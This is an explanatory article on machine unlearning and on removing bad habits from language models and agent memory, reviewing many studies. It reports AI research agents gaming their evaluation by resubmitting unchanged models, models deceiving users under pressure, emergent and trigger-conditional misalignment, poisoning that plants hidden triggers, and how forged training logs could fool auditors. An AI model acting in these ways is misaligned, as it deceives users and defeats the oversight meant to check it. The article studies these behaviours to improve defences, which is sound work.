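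Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) compared these methods on Zephyr-7B in *DUET*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on hazardous biology questions and on MMLU, a broad exam. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain set | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 |
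| NPO, with retain set | 63.2 | 57.6 |
| RMU, without retain set | 25.8 | 25.5 |
| RMU, with retain set | 31.9 | 57.2 |

Gradient ascent alone reduced the model to guessing at everything. Adding a penalty for changes on the retain set preserved the model's other abilities, but it also preserved nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. Only RMU with a retain set separated the hazardous knowledge from the other abilities, at least on questions this broad. NPO did almost nothing here, although it had a strong effect on the same model in the WMDP++ tests. The settings probably explain much of the difference.

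None of these objectives specifies which weights to change. Gradient ascent and NPO target the model's output, RMU targets the signals partway through the model, and many different weight changes can meet either target. For example, lowering b would stop the two-weight model from producing 6 but leave a at 2.

### Do they change the right weights?

Normally nobody can check this, because nobody knows where a network stores a given fact. Boglioni and colleagues made it possible to check by choosing where the facts would be stored. They continued the training of two open models, one with one billion weights and the other with seven billion, on text that included the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary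 text could update any weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

After unlearning, they scored every weight by how much it had changed, or by how far the change reversed the original learning. They then calculated

precision = the chance that a random forget-set weight scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere

A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. Boglioni and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the weights and used each method's best result.

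They tested three unlearning methods. SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, changes weights throughout the network. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first try to find the parts that hold the knowledge, then change only those. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the highest precision, but at 0.515 it was barely better than chance. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle", a version of gradient difference that was allowed to change only the correct weights and so had a much higher precision of 0.915.

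The oracle's removal also lasted better. Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, then asked it 200 times about each person in the forget set. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses. But SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone and driving-licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. Precision and lasting removal may therefore be linked, but not reliably enough to infer one from the other.

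It's also unclear how closely the test resembles ordinary training, which doesn't confine a fact to a chosen 5% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge may have no definite location. Even perfect precision wouldn't prevent the failure in the two-weight model. A method that changed only weight a, the one the bad update changed, would leave weight b wrong.

### Data shards and adapters

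Engineers who expect to remove something later can prepare for it during training. One approach, from *Machine Unlearning*, is to train separate models on separate *shards* of the data and combine their answers, for example by voting. Engineers can then remove an example exactly by retraining only the model whose shard contained it, without that example, because no model's training depends on another's.

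With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining at most 5% of the system. More deletions require more retraining, and twenty from random places would affect about 13 shards on average. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it weaker. This is a serious drawback for language models, whose abilities depend on large amounts of text. No information passes between the shards during training, but a copy of the deleted text in another shard would stay in the system.

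An adapter is cheaper. LoRA adds two thin trained blocks, A and B, to a block of original weights W, so that the model computes with

W + B·A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. Two adapter blocks that are eight wide contain 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. Detaching the adapter leaves the model with exactly the W it had before.

This works only if the rest of the system hasn't adjusted to the adapter. Suppose the shop trains one adapter on its returns policy, then trains a second to write emails while the first is still attached. The second adapter is then in the position of b. Detaching the first removes the false rule but may spoil the emails, and the second may still contain traces of the rule. Training each adapter on the bare model avoids this, although the two may then work badly together. If the shop merges an adapter into W and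 continues training, it loses the clean separation entirely.

### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside part of a network for unwanted knowledge from the start of training. In each layer of their larger model they reserved one of 32 attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 other internal units. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

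- Text labelled as unwanted can update only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model has to manage without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way.

At the end, the engineers set the reserved weights to zero.

The harmless text deals with the problem in the two-weight model. This is like training the later skill partly with *a* switched back to 1, so that *b* can't come to rely on the bad value. The remaining text matters because no labelling is perfect. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also updates mostly those weights.

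Shilov and colleagues measured how much of this text leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they had zeroed the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. It had really seen 144 million unlabelled ones, so

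leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

If the engineers had simply filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text, which is 100% leakage by this measure. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest in this comparison was tiny by current standards.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They measured each loss by how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same level. For biology it was 99% less, so the model had lost almost all of the subject. For medicine, chemistry and the environment it was 38%, and for general topics 5%. Filtering out only the biology articles caused a 7% loss on the related subjects, while filtering out the related articles too caused a 67% loss. Both filters slightly improved the model's general knowledge, because the training time went to other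 articles.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained several models on a mixture of biology and other text until they matched an unfiltered model on biology. This took 50 steps for the model treated with RMU, 325 for the one trained without biology articles, and 350 for both the model with masked training and the one trained under the stricter filter. The masked model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. A filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge, progressed similarly in the later stages of retraining.

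All these figures measure how well the models predict text, and the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Masked training also requires engineers to know what they will want to remove before training starts. It might suit a laboratory that wants one version of a model with detailed knowledge of virology and one without. It wouldn't have helped the shop, which didn't know the rule was false.

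### Training a fresh model

If nobody prepared for the removal, engineers can discard the old weights. Lee and colleagues first showed why this might be necessary. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it, which showed that copying the outputs hadn't removed the Korean from its weights.

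A student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two-weight model suggests why. The student is trained only on outputs, and an output of 6 could come from either 2 × 3 or 1 × 6.

In practice there is no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used a suppressed model as the teacher. They suppressed it with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's answers on the forget set as uncertain as possible, then distilled it into a fresh student. In both the language and arithmetic experiments, the students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers. Some were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

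Training a fresh student costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as the suppressed model itself when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. The engineers then distil the teacher's outputs into the student until it has recovered its useful abilities. More damage made relearning slower, but repair took more compute. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on filtered data did, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

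The results were weaker on Gemma 2, a ready-made model with two billion weights. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

A student also inherits its teacher's faults. If someone restores *a* to 1 and the output falls to 3, a fresh student will learn to produce 3. In the arithmetic experiment, the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. The RMU teacher got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher trained to be uncertain. The RMU teacher's student also resisted relearning less well than the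 other teacher's student.

Zhong and colleagues found the same problem with teachers that had unlearned too much. Their usual teacher is the original model with an instruction to behave as if it had never heard of, say, Harry Potter. The student learns to respond that way without the instruction. They also tried a teacher that gradient ascent had badly damaged. The two middle columns show how closely the answers matched the correct ones, out of 100:

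| Model | Harry Potter | Other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Student of the instructed teacher | 4.3 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 17.4 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Same, copying it only on Harry Potter | 18.0 | 77.8 | 57.6 |

The student that copied the damaged teacher did worse on every measure, including forgetting. When the student copied the teacher only on Harry Potter, it kept much more of its other knowledge but didn't forget any better. But Zhong and colleagues start every student from the original weights, and Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests that even the best of these students might quickly relearn what it forgot.

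### Certifying the process

In the two-weight model, a run that never included the bad update could also have ended with a = 2 and b = 3. Because the final weights can't prove whether an update was included, Thudi and colleagues look for proof of unlearning in the training process instead.

A training log does not prove on its own that a model was trained without the unwanted data, because the owner can forge it. The log lists the checkpoints and the batch that led from each to the next, so an auditor can repeat any step and compare the result. The auditor has to accept a small error because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues showed how an owner could exploit this tolerance. The owner keeps every checkpoint from the original run and replaces only the batches that contained the unwanted data, choosing others that produce nearly the same step. The log now describes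 training without the data, although the model is unchanged. The researchers therefore call for outside scrutiny of the process itself and suggest cryptographic methods that prove which computation the owner ran.

Later work suggests such forgeries are easier to catch. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors in forged steps with actual rounding errors. The forged errors were often orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who based the tolerance on actual rounding errors would reject the log. Suliman and colleagues also discuss Baluta and colleagues' stricter proposal to allow no error, which works only if the auditor has the original hardware and software. They suspect a perfect forgery is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

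*The Measure of Deception* (2025) puts a limit on how much data could pass as a substitute. For a tolerance of ε, the share of possible data that would work is bounded by

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the training step. With ε at 0.01 and d − r at 20, the bound is 10⁻²⁰. An honest batch is therefore very unlikely to match by accident, but a forger doesn't choose at random. *zkUnlearner* (2025) follows Thudi and colleagues' own suggestion. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation took place without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known ways of forging batches.

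*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues against relying on process records because checkpoints are fragile, easy to fake and often missing. It proposes testing the model's outputs instead. However, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed with image classifiers that an owner can produce outputs that pass such tests while leaving the model's internal processing intact. They agree that ordinary services can rarely supply a full training record, and propose checking whether the model's activations change more on the forget set than on similar retained examples after unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also recommends internal access for high-stakes cases.

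*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes judging unlearning methods by whether they leave evidence that a user can check, as well as by forgetting, retained ability and privacy. None of the 11 existing methods it tested did well on all four. Its own method makes the model treat deleted and retained examples differently, in a way that an auditor can detect but ordinary users can't. Detecting this difference shows that the operator did something to the right records, but it is weaker evidence that the records' influence is gone, because the operator added the difference deliberately.

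Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test an unlearning procedure by running it many times. In each run, a program secretly picks half of a set of candidate batches, trains a model on them and the retain set, and then unlearns them. The auditor guesses from the resulting model which batches were used. If unlearning works perfectly, the guesses are right about half the time. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε in the formal definition of approximate unlearning.

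In small tests on images and Shakespeare's text, methods with mathematical guarantees passed. One of them, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training without the data to be forgotten. For gradient ascent and other methods without guarantees, the lower limit on ε often exceeded 50. A guarantee with an ε that large would be useless, because some outcome is more than 10²¹ times more likely under one of the two procedures being compared than under the other.

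A cleverer auditor might still guess better, and the test doesn't show whether an operator ran the procedure on a particular model. To check that, the auditor needs a trustworthy record of the run.

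## Can a bad habit be removed as well as a fact?

An auditor can check whether a training run left out certain data only if somebody can identify that data, and often nobody can identify the data behind a habit. Suppose the shop's model has also picked up a tendency to agree with whatever customers claim. The tendency may come from a slight eagerness to please in thousands of transcripts, none of which states it, and it may affect conversations that have nothing to do with returns.

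The shop can't remove all agreement either, because customers are often right. Somebody has to decide which agreement is acceptable, as with the request about bombs that Yoon and colleagues discuss.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, describe the task as making a model unlearn when to deceive, rather than what it knows. One of their two models, QwQ-32B, has learned that Concorde was assembled in Filton. When instructed in its system prompt to please the user, it still confirms the user's wrong guess, so making it forget the correct answer would only make things worse.

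They therefore built the forget set from the model's own lapses. They asked each question once neutrally and once under pressure, and kept the cases where the model answered truthfully the first time and falsely the second. This produced 2,760 cases for QwQ and 1,359 for the other model, R1, a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights. *RepSelect* (2026) starts from 250 prompts that each have a flattering and an impartial answer. The flattering answers are the forget set and the impartial ones are the retain set, so the training protects the model's ability to answer those same prompts. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) adds that a model may still be able to describe an unwanted persona after the removal, but it should answer constructively rather than with refusals or nonsense.

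### Reversing emergent misalignment

The best-studied habit of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, although neither subject appeared in the training data.

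Emergent misalignment looked easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

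On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps of retraining. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice had mostly stopped the habit of writing insecure code from spreading to other behaviour, but had done less to remove the habit itself. A tester who only chatted with the model would have missed the insecure code that remained.

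Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's activations down into simpler features, here about 2.1 million. One feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. They suggest that narrow bad training strengthens a character the model had already learned from its original data, which then behaves badly everywhere. This would explain why a small number of good examples helped. Those examples may only have had to weaken the character, without undoing the rest of what 6,000 bad examples had changed.

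Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers can *steer* a running model by adding or subtracting that direction. Subtracting the "toxic persona" direction reduced misalignment in the misaligned models, and adding it to ordinary GPT-4o caused misalignment. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it is suppression in the sense used earlier.

Other experiments with internal directions had more mixed results:

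- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Two ways of steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Yet its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%, so a tester who measured only honesty would have called the repair a complete success.
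- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that deleting a persona direction from a model with 32 billion weights cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. It also describes a small experiment by another team in which steering away from the persona *during* the bad training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%.
- *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to selected features during the bad training. This prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but with further passes it emerged anyway.
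- *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning reduced misalignment more than steering did in agents that work from images and text, and that neither removed it completely.

### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

A model can also pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that taught it the habit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On eight standard questions, it gave almost no misaligned answers. They then added a system prompt that asked for each answer in the form of a Python string, a cue from the coding data. The rate of misaligned answers rose tenfold, to 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, while GPT-4o without any fine-tuning stayed at zero. The second round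 of training had therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment.

Mixing the good and bad examples together worked much less well. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the ordinary questions but to 25.0% with the coding prompt. Reducing insecure code to 20% of the mixture lowered that second rate only to 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues infer that models can learn a separate character for each kind of prompt.

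The cue doesn't have to match the training data exactly. Dubiński and colleagues also studied *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the conduct seem acceptable or expected. The hope is that the model won't show the conduct without that instruction. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's life, presented as its own, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

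Adding clean data can even make matters worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can give a model a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates when they are mixed with clean, contrasting examples. Dilution is therefore not a rollback, because the bad examples are still in the training data and their effect depends on the other data around them.

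### Unlearning the poisoned examples

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning works when the operator does know which examples were poisoned. The conditions were generous, with eight unlearning methods given the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the compute used for the original training. The models were ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that judged film reviews.

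The experiments used three broad kinds of poisoned training data. The first lowers a model's accuracy in general, the second produces a chosen mistake in particular cases, and the third adds faint random noise to some examples. The noise hardly affects accuracy, but anyone who kept a copy of it can detect its trace in the trained model, which makes it a sensitive test of whether unlearning has left any of the poison's effect behind.

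No method removed all three kinds of poison. Continuing to train the image classifier on clean data worked fairly well against the first kind. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. But it typically failed to remove the other two kinds, even though the model's accuracy stayed good. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories, although it did better against the other poisons in images. The noise test showed that none of the methods had completely removed the poisoned examples, although most looked successful on a standard privacy test, which checks whether a model is unusually confident about examples it was trained on.

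Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing them takes more steps. They also move the weights roughly at right angles to the direction in which clean examples push, so more clean training may never reverse the shift, just as walking north can't undo a mile walked east. If this holds for larger models too, an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples themselves.

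An operator may not have found all the poisoned training examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining then fails, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the examples that were missed. Their method works from a partial list. Its average loss of accuracy is 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the older method it builds on, which was one of the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested. *MUBox* (2025) later compared a range of methods on image classifiers and found that success still varied greatly with the type and amount of poison.

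### Training the right behaviour instead

More recent work on language models does better by training the wanted behaviour directly. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The model then followed hints to a wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Gradient ascent on the examples that had taught it to cheat reduced this rate only to 44.7%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 new questions with misleading hints and correct answers reduced it to 5.9%.

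They also tried two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that score well. Their own method, PEARL, makes the model start some answers partway through one of its old, cheating answers and rewards it for recovering. The idea is that ordinary training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so the habit survives further in. This table shows how often each repaired model followed a misleading hint:

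| Method | After the repair | After 6,000 harmless examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The harmless examples were worked solutions to unrelated reasoning problems, yet they roughly doubled the cheating in every case. An operator who tested the model only on the day of the repair would have underestimated how much it would later cheat.

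GPT-OSS-20B already followed 26.1% of the hints before it was trained to cheat. A perfect rollback would have restored that rate, much as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored an earlier version that was itself too sycophantic. All three repairs reduced the rate to well below 26.1%. For a bad habit this is an improvement, even though the repaired model differs from one that never had the bad training.

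A low cheating rate can also mean that the model is broken. Gradient ascent cut the cheating rate of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on emergent misalignment from insecure code. Fine-tuning on general safety examples lowered misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, and PEARL lowered them to 1.0%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8% with safety fine-tuning and under 2% with PEARL. Harmless training changed the rates little, so the doubling seen with the cheating habit doesn't always happen.

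Other studies found that the old behaviour returned more easily. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) showed that models learn a kind of data faster if they have been trained on it before, and that a few steps of harmful training can bring back emergent misalignment after a harmless round has reversed it. Tang and Khanna trained models to give the same answers under pressure as they gave without it, which cut deception on new questions from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1. Ten training steps on deceptive answers then restored most of it. The same ten steps had less effect on the original models, producing deception on only 44% and 31% of the questions where those models had not already deceived. The repaired models had therefore probably retained something that made deception easier to relearn.

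In the first experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A tester should therefore match the repair data to the bad data in length and format before attributing the repair to the data's content.

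### Useful conduct close to the habit

Tang and Khanna's first repair also had a serious side effect: the models, which had learned from answers written without the system prompt, began to ignore system prompts in general. Standard tests didn't reveal this, as scores in general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. Before the repair, QwQ kept 27 of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep, such as a surprise party, and R1 kept 28. Afterwards, each kept two. The share of harmless system instructions they followed fell from 94.2% to 74.8% in QwQ and from 82.4% to 54.8% in R1.

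To prevent this, Tang and Khanna made two changes, neither of which was enough alone. They added a short passage to the reasoning in each training answer in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to give in. They also put harmless uses of the system prompt into the retain set. Deception stayed at 1.0% in QwQ and 2.5% in R1. QwQ kept 28 of the secrets and R1 kept 25, and both followed system instructions about as well as before.

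Both models still lost some justified agreement. When a user suggested the correct answer to a question that the model could already answer, QwQ's agreement fell from 95% to 91% and R1's from 96% to 77%. When the model couldn't answer the question alone, agreement with a correct user fell from about 80% to 30% or less in both. Tang and Khanna regard this second drop as a reasonable change of policy, since a model that can't answer the question can't tell a correct suggestion from a false one. A shop might disagree if its customers usually have information that the model lacks, such as what was in the parcel.

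Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information, in open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. Five agents at a time proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor and shared the results, for up to 48 hours. Models trained with the leading methods did better than the untreated model on all ten failures, in tests the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations of several turns.

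To guard against damage, Chen and colleagues tested each repaired model on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original's. This check catches large losses but misses smaller ones. With 300 questions and scores near 60%, for example, the intervals separate only after a drop of about 11 points. They acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and that they haven't tested whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such a check could miss damage like the loss of secret-keeping in QwQ and R1.

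Cheating by the agents is another reason to keep some tests hidden. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, 26 of which resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded all 39.

### A test for a removed habit

For the shop's over-agreeable model, a test would cover five situations:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the habit first appeared | A customer wrongly says that a parcel came last week and asks for a refund |
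| Far from it | A colleague asks for an opinion on a weak marketing plan |
| Near a possible trigger | The same requests, laid out like the transcripts that taught the habit |
| After harmless training | All of the above, after fine-tuning on product descriptions |
| Useful conduct nearby | A customer's complaint is correct, or an upset customer needs a kind reply |

If the team still has the model from before the bad training, its results give a baseline for each row. They shouldn't automatically be the target, because that model may have had a milder form of the same habit.

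In the first two rows, the shop should ask every factual question three ways: with a false claim from the customer, with no claim and with a true one. If the model gets the answer wrong even with no claim, it lacks the knowledge, so a wrong answer after a false claim doesn't necessarily mean it is giving in. Comparing its answers to false and true claims shows whether it has stopped flattering customers or merely started contradicting them. Settings far from those used to train the repair need separate results, because the repair may only partly work in some of them. Tang and Khanna's first method cut deception to between 3% and 10% under several kinds of pressure that it hadn't trained on, but it only halved the rate at which the models lied about facts when a system prompt gave them a role that called for lying.

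If nobody knows the trigger, the shop can take features from the suspect transcripts, such as their layout, typical names and system prompt, and test them separately and together. It should also test instructions that resemble the original in form but differ in meaning. Detecting rare failures takes many answers. At the 0.41% failure rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured, the shop would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Those failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so a test that used other questions might miss them even with that many answers.

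The internal features that Wang and colleagues found could help here if the shop has access to the weights. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers still looked entirely normal.

The fourth row needs the same control as a relearning test, a model that never had the habit, if the shop has one. The last row needs separate scores for warmth and for justified agreement, because a model can lose one without the other. People who don't know which version they are reading could rate the replies to upset customers for kindness. Justified agreement is easier to score, since the shop's records show which complaints were correct.

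## Does deleting a memory remove what was built from it?

An agent can pick up a false rule by writing it into its memory, without any change to its weights. After a conversation, the agent saves whatever looks useful. Before a later reply, a search program finds the saved entries that best match the request and pastes them into the model's prompt.

Agents also build new records, such as summaries, plans and skills, from old entries. These records are the agent's *derived state*, and deleting the original entry doesn't necessarily change or remove them.

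### How one record spreads

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where a single item can leave traces: conversation logs, summary cards, search indexes, lessons, shared stores and audit records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds workflow rules, permissions, cached plans and anything the agent has sent to outside systems.

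Suppose that on Monday the shop's agent saves a note with the false rule about express replacements, and that staff find the note and delete it on Friday. This is what they might leave behind:

| Day | What the agent or its software stores | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The note | Gone |
| Monday night | A summary of the day's notes, with the rule reworded | Still there |
| Monday night | Search-index entries for the note and the summary | The summary's entry still leads to the rule |
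| Tuesday | A plan for the week's open cases | Still includes express deliveries |
| Wednesday | A cached version of a long prompt that contained the note | There until the software discards it |
| Thursday | A procedure for broken crockery: check the date, book the express courier | Still there, with no mention of the rule |

The record can also change as it spreads. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, a user made a claim to an agent in one session, and the agent faced related questions in another. Agents sometimes recorded the claim more confidently than the user had stated it, and they relied on it less after the researchers edited their notes. An agent could similarly record a customer's guess about the shop's policy as the actual policy.

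The cache is harder to inspect because it holds numbers instead of text. After a model reads a long prompt, software often stores the results in a cache so that the model doesn't have to read the prompt again. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which a model made different decisions from cached numbers than from a fresh reading of the same visible text. The cache carried information from the context in which the software had built it, and a reviewer who saw only the text could miss that information.

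An agent may learn its next skill from records of using the last one, so procedures can have descendants too. In another study in the same survey, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the performance the agent had lost. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not everything, and the researchers could remove them all only because they knew what every one was.

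### A twin that never heard the secret

*AfterDeleteBench* (October 2026) measured what survives a deletion by comparing pairs of agents. One agent received a record containing an invented code, the software built a summary of the agent's records, and the record was then deleted. Its twin went through the same steps with a harmless record instead. Both were then asked a question of the form "What is my …?" The twins shared a model, background records and scoring rules, so any difference in recovery had to come from the deleted record.

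Qwen2.5-7B, the main model, gave the exact code in 68% of 200 pairs. In another 200 pairs, with unfamiliar wording and kinds of code, it did so in 64%. The twins never did. When the agents kept individual records but no summary, no agent recovered a code after the deletion, which suggests that the leak came from the summary.

These averages combine two very different results. In the first 200 pairs, the agent recovered 136 of the 150 codes (91%) that at least one record had stated outright, but none of the 50 codes whose parts were in separate records. The high figure is less surprising given that the "summary" was just the text of all the records joined together, so the code was still in the prompt and the model copied it.

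A second experiment tested whether an agent needs a surviving copy at all. Each code now had a region, a memorable word and a number, and a public rule gave their order. The researchers left either the whole code in memory or only its three labelled parts, in separate records. The table shows the percentage of codes recovered from 104 pairs, first with familiar vocabulary and then with unfamiliar vocabulary:

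| Model | Whole code left | Only the parts left | Parts left, then summaries rebuilt | Number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 / 59 | 82 / 62 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 72 | 99 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Phi-3 medium | 96 / 97 | 92 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

So the agents rebuilt 62% to 99% of the codes from their parts, although searching memory for the deleted text would have found nothing. In the last column, where the number was missing, no model could give the whole code, so a test that counts only complete secrets would score the deletion as perfect. But the other two parts still appeared in 66% to 100% of cases.

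The zeros in the previous column come from software that kept a list of the records used in each summary. When the researchers deleted a record, the software discarded every summary that listed it and built a new one from the remaining records. This worked in every setting they tried, but they had designed the benchmark so that the lists were complete. The result shows that rebuilding works when the software can identify everything built from the deleted record.

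An agent can also put a deleted code back into memory by recovering it and saving its own answer. The researchers tested a filter that rejects any new entry matching the deleted code, and it blocked all of them. Of 76 Qwen agents that had revealed a code, all 76 revealed it again in a new session without the filter, and 64 still did with it, because the filter left the old summary in place. Saving the answer made little difference for Mistral and Phi-3, which nearly always recovered the code again without it.

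### An answer in the wrong field

Mistral and Phi-3 at first appeared to leak nothing. The benchmark required each model to put its answer in an inner field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read an outer field. A model that followed the instructions exactly therefore scored zero, whatever it revealed.

The researchers hadn't kept the replies from those first runs, so they couldn't check them. They repeated the test on 104 new pairs and saved the replies. Mistral's official score was again zero, but 77 of its replies contained the code, and so did 78 of Phi-3's. Once the instructions named the field that the program read, Mistral's score rose to 72% and Phi-3's to 75%, but Qwen's fell from 70% to 62% after the same correction.

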